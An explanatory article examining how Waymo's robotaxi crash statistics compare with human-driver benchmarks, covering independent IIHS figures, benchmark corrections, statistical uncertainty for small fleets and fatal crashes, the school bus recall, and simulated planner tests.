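The largest improvement is at junctions, where Waymo had 15 injury crashes between vehicles and human drivers would have had about 404. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed paper by Waymo's researchers, had already found a 96% reduction at junctions after 56.7 million miles, with an interval of 87% to 99%. Waymo had 88 rear-end crashes with injuries, only 48% fewer than human drivers would have had, and these now make up nearly half of all its injury crashes.

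### An independent count

Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American car insurers fund, did their own comparison in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). They started from the crash reports that operators of automated vehicles must file with NHTSA. These include many incidents that no driver would report to the police, such as a car scraping its underside on the way into a car park.

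After removing duplicates, the researchers had 977 incidents from 2021 to 2024. They excluded about a quarter because the car was not on a public road, a person was driving, or there was no real crash. They read the descriptions of the other 736 and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They answered yes or maybe for 159, of which 64 involved Waymo cars with no human driver.

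Those 64 crashes happened over about 50 million miles, a rate of 1.28 per million. Human drivers in the same urban areas had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles, excluding motorways. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with an interval of 60% to 75%.

The judgement about calling the police is subjective, and the study is a preprint. But the researchers compared their answers with signs of police involvement in the reports. They found these signs in 68% of the crashes they had judged reportable and 16% of the others, so their judgements were at least related to whether the police were involved.

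In the study's two-vehicle rear-end crashes, Waymo's cars hit the vehicle in front twice, and another vehicle hit them from behind 13 times. Their rate of hitting others was 91% lower than the human rate. Their rate of being hit was 40% lower, but the confidence interval for that result just includes no difference.

### How much the benchmark matters

In September 2026, Waymo called its data "unequivocal" and said that at least 841 people had avoided injuries. That number is the difference between 1,024 expected injury crashes and 183 actual ones, assuming one injured person per crash, so it depends heavily on the estimate of expected crashes.

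One correction in that benchmark divides the police-reported rate of injury crashes by 0.68, to account for the 32% that people don't report to the police. Without it, the reduction in injury crashes would be 74% instead of 82%. Waymo does not make this correction to the benchmarks for airbag deployments and serious injuries, which probably makes its reductions in those crashes look slightly smaller.

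A second correction accounts for where the cars drive. Suppose human drivers have six injury crashes per million miles in a city's centre and one in its suburbs, and do a fifth of their driving in the centre, so their average is two. A taxi fleet that does four-fifths of its driving in the centre should be compared with a benchmark of five, because human drivers would average five if they drove where the taxis do. Waymo applies this method to small areas of each city.

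The effect is very large in San Francisco, where Waymo's benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles. Teoh and colleagues' figure for the whole urban area is 1.27, or 1.87 after the same correction for unreported crashes. In Phoenix and Los Angeles, the two sources' figures are almost identical after that correction.

San Francisco accounts for 30% of Waymo's miles but over half of the injury crashes expected from human drivers. Using a human crash rate of 1.87 there instead of 6.71 would lower the overall reduction from 82% to 71%, and the number of crashes avoided from 841 to about 440. Waymo's adjustment is probably closer to the truth, since its taxis drive largely in dense traffic and the urban area includes quiet suburbs. Even so, the narrow confidence intervals understate the uncertainty about the size of the benefit.

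Some differences remain uncorrected. Waymo can't adjust for time of day, because the data on human mileage are annual averages. Its taxis may drive more at night, when crashes are more common, which would make the human benchmark too low. On the other hand, 48% of the Waymo crashes in the IIHS study happened on roads with a speed limit of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of the human ones. If the taxis keep to slower streets, that explains some of their lower injury rate.

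### Empty cars and average drivers

A robotaxi on its way to pick up a customer is empty, so a crash can injure only people outside it. Of the 64 Waymo cars in the IIHS sample, 31 were empty, and their crashes were less likely to injure anyone than those of occupied cars.

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) estimated the size of this effect from the reports of all operators. Among the more severe crashes of driverless cars, 14% caused an injury when the car was empty and 44% when it was occupied. Overall, 28% of these crashes caused an injury, compared with 66% for human-driven cars. Empty cars therefore explained about 42% of the gap.

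If Waymo's cars had always carried someone, and the proportions in Jang's data held for them, their injury-crash rate would be about 1.6 times as high, and the reduction would be roughly 72% instead of 82%. This estimate is crude, partly because trips with passengers may follow different routes from empty ones. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in its car, and that crashes with airbag deployment fell by about as much as injury crashes. That is a good reason to think empty cars account for only a small part of the reduction.

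Another objection is that the human average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones, often in old cars. Teoh and colleagues point out that beating this average doesn't make a system safe. Waymo answers that the comparison measures the effect of adding its taxis to existing traffic. It also cites a study with the insurer Swiss Re that covered 25 million miles and used cars from 2018 to 2021 as a separate benchmark. Waymo had 86% fewer property damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims than those newer cars, an advantage only slightly smaller than the one it had over all cars.

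Human taxi drivers might be a fairer benchmark for a taxi service. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) tried this comparison with ride-hailing data from San Francisco, but at the time Waymo had reported only about a million miles from its driverless pilot there. Waymo argues that public data on such drivers are still too limited to compare different kinds of crash.

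### Too few deaths to count

Waymo doesn't publish a separate rate for fatal crashes, because it considers the mileage too low to detect a difference. As a rough check, human drivers on comparable streets were involved in a fatal crash once per 45 million miles in the IIHS figures, which would mean about six times over Waymo's 271 million miles.

Waymo had three crashes with serious injury or death, so between zero and three of its crashes were fatal. If none were, the result would be hard to attribute to chance, because a fleet with the human rate of fatal crashes would have none over this distance only about once in 400 times. If all three were fatal, a fleet with the human rate would have three or fewer 15% of the time. A single fatal crash can therefore change the strength of the conclusion considerably, and the benchmark of six fatal crashes is itself approximate.

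Waymo has also tested its software on simulated versions of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. The software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results are encouraging but depend on how the simulated road users behave.

### What a small fleet can show

A short crash record can be misleading, as Waymo's was in Austin. In the IIHS data, Waymo's crash rate there was slightly higher than human drivers' rate, but the comparison was based on only two crashes in less than 0.6 million miles. Waymo's true rate could have been anywhere from an eighth of the human rate to nearly four times as high. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles in Austin and reports 84% fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

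Tesla's driverless taxis have a much shorter record than Waymo's. Tesla has to report their crashes to NHTSA, but operators don't have to report mileage. Waymo is the only major robotaxi operator that publishes its driverless miles voluntarily, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026). *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes incident reports, which alert a regulator to individual events, from studies that relate crashes to the driving that produced them.

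The number of reports from each company is a poor measure of safety. A company with a larger fleet can file more reports even if its cars are safer. The counts include very minor collisions, such as the 41% of Waymo's reported collisions that changed the vehicles' speed by less than 1 mph. NHTSA also raised the property-damage threshold for reporting in June 2025, before all of Tesla's driverless-taxi reports but after many of Waymo's.

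Kothari reported that Tesla's taxis had passed 10 million autonomous miles. If Waymo's average benchmarks apply to those miles, human drivers would have had about two crashes with serious injuries over the same distance. An equally safe fleet would have none 12% of the time, so even if the taxis drove every mile without a supervisor and had no such crashes, that would not show that they were safer than human drivers.

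Over ten million miles, human drivers would have had about 38 crashes causing an injury of any severity. A fleet as good as Waymo's would have about seven, which would be enough to show a real improvement, though the true reduction could be anywhere from 62% to 93%. A fleet 20% better than people would have about 30, and chance could easily explain that difference. Ten million miles is therefore enough to detect a very large improvement but not a modest one, and only if the company publishes exactly which miles it counted.

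Leaving out the largest operator also makes Jang's results less certain. In the more severe rear-end crashes, driverless cars hit the vehicle in front about 12 times for every 100 times that another vehicle hit them from behind, with an interval of 5 to 23. Without the largest operator, the estimate is 14, but the interval widens to between 0 and 45.

### Passing a stopped school bus

Crash rates also leave out dangerous driving that doesn't cause a crash. In December 2025, Waymo recalled its taxis because they could drive past school buses that had stopped with their red lights flashing. Drivers must normally wait, since children may be crossing the road. Austin's school district reported further violations after Waymo began updating the software.

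The injury statistics don't count a taxi that passes a stopped school bus without hitting anyone, but they do count a crash in which a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. The Verge Today's *Waymo 170 million miles safety crashes injuries* reports that the car was travelling at about 17 mph and that, according to Waymo, it braked to about 6 mph before the impact. The braking probably made the injuries less severe, whereas passing the school buses was safe only if no child was in the way.

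The school bus rule is difficult to learn for the same reason. A car that passes a stopped bus when the road happens to be clear gets no collision penalty, so the model can't learn the duty to wait from that penalty. To learn it by imitation, the model needs recordings of people waiting, and it has to connect the waiting with the bus's lights and stop arm rather than with the traffic in front. A moderate improvement, like the one Zheng and colleagues got from extra examples of a rare manoeuvre, is not enough, because a car that passes a quarter fewer stopped buses still breaks the law regularly.

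Developers can instead write such a rule into the software, but the car must still recognise the situation. The recall doesn't show how many examples a model needs, because the fault could have been in recognising the signals, in a learned decision or in a rule that engineers wrote.

For a more controlled comparison, *Dash2Sim* (Ghosh, Pittaluga and colleagues, 2026) turned dashcam videos of American roadworks into 2,201 simulated scenes. It gave each planner an exact description of the surroundings, so mistakes in detecting objects could not affect the results. With replayed traffic, three planners trained on a million ordinary driving scenes scored between 18 and 33 out of 100, and a planner built from rules scored 53.

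Adding a rule-based safety check to Pluto, one of the learned planners, raised its score from 33 to 58 and lowered its collision rate from 10.5% to 4.7%. But every planner, including Pluto with the check, often failed to make the lane changes that the cones required. Ghosh and colleagues suggest that learned planners would benefit from more recordings of roadworks.

### Which part of the system deserves the credit

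The two versions of Pluto also show why a fleet's crash record isn't enough to tell whether its training method is good. Both versions used the same learned network, but the rules made one have less than half as many collisions as the other. Somebody who saw only the better version's results might credit the training data for the improvement.

Many more things could explain a Waymo taxi's record. It uses lidar and radar as well as cameras, drives in mapped areas, and is designed to keep to the speed limit. Staff can also give it information remotely when it meets something unusual, which Waymo says is part of why the company has been able to expand safely. Even a difference in the kinds of crash is hard to interpret. Jang found that crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path made up a much smaller share of driverless crashes than of human drivers' crashes. Either better judgement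 of oncoming traffic or routes with fewer difficult turns would have this effect.

Comparing two versions of the same system would remove most of these differences, but it would take a great deal of driving. Waymo combines all its software versions in its statistics, partly because smaller groups would contain too few crashes. If a new training method lowered the rate of injury crashes by 20%, from 0.67 to 0.54 per million miles, each version would have to drive about 420 million miles to show the difference by the statistical standard in Kalra and Paddock's formula. That is more than the whole fleet had driven by June 2026. At four million miles a week, it would take two years per version, and Waymo would probably have replaced both long before then.
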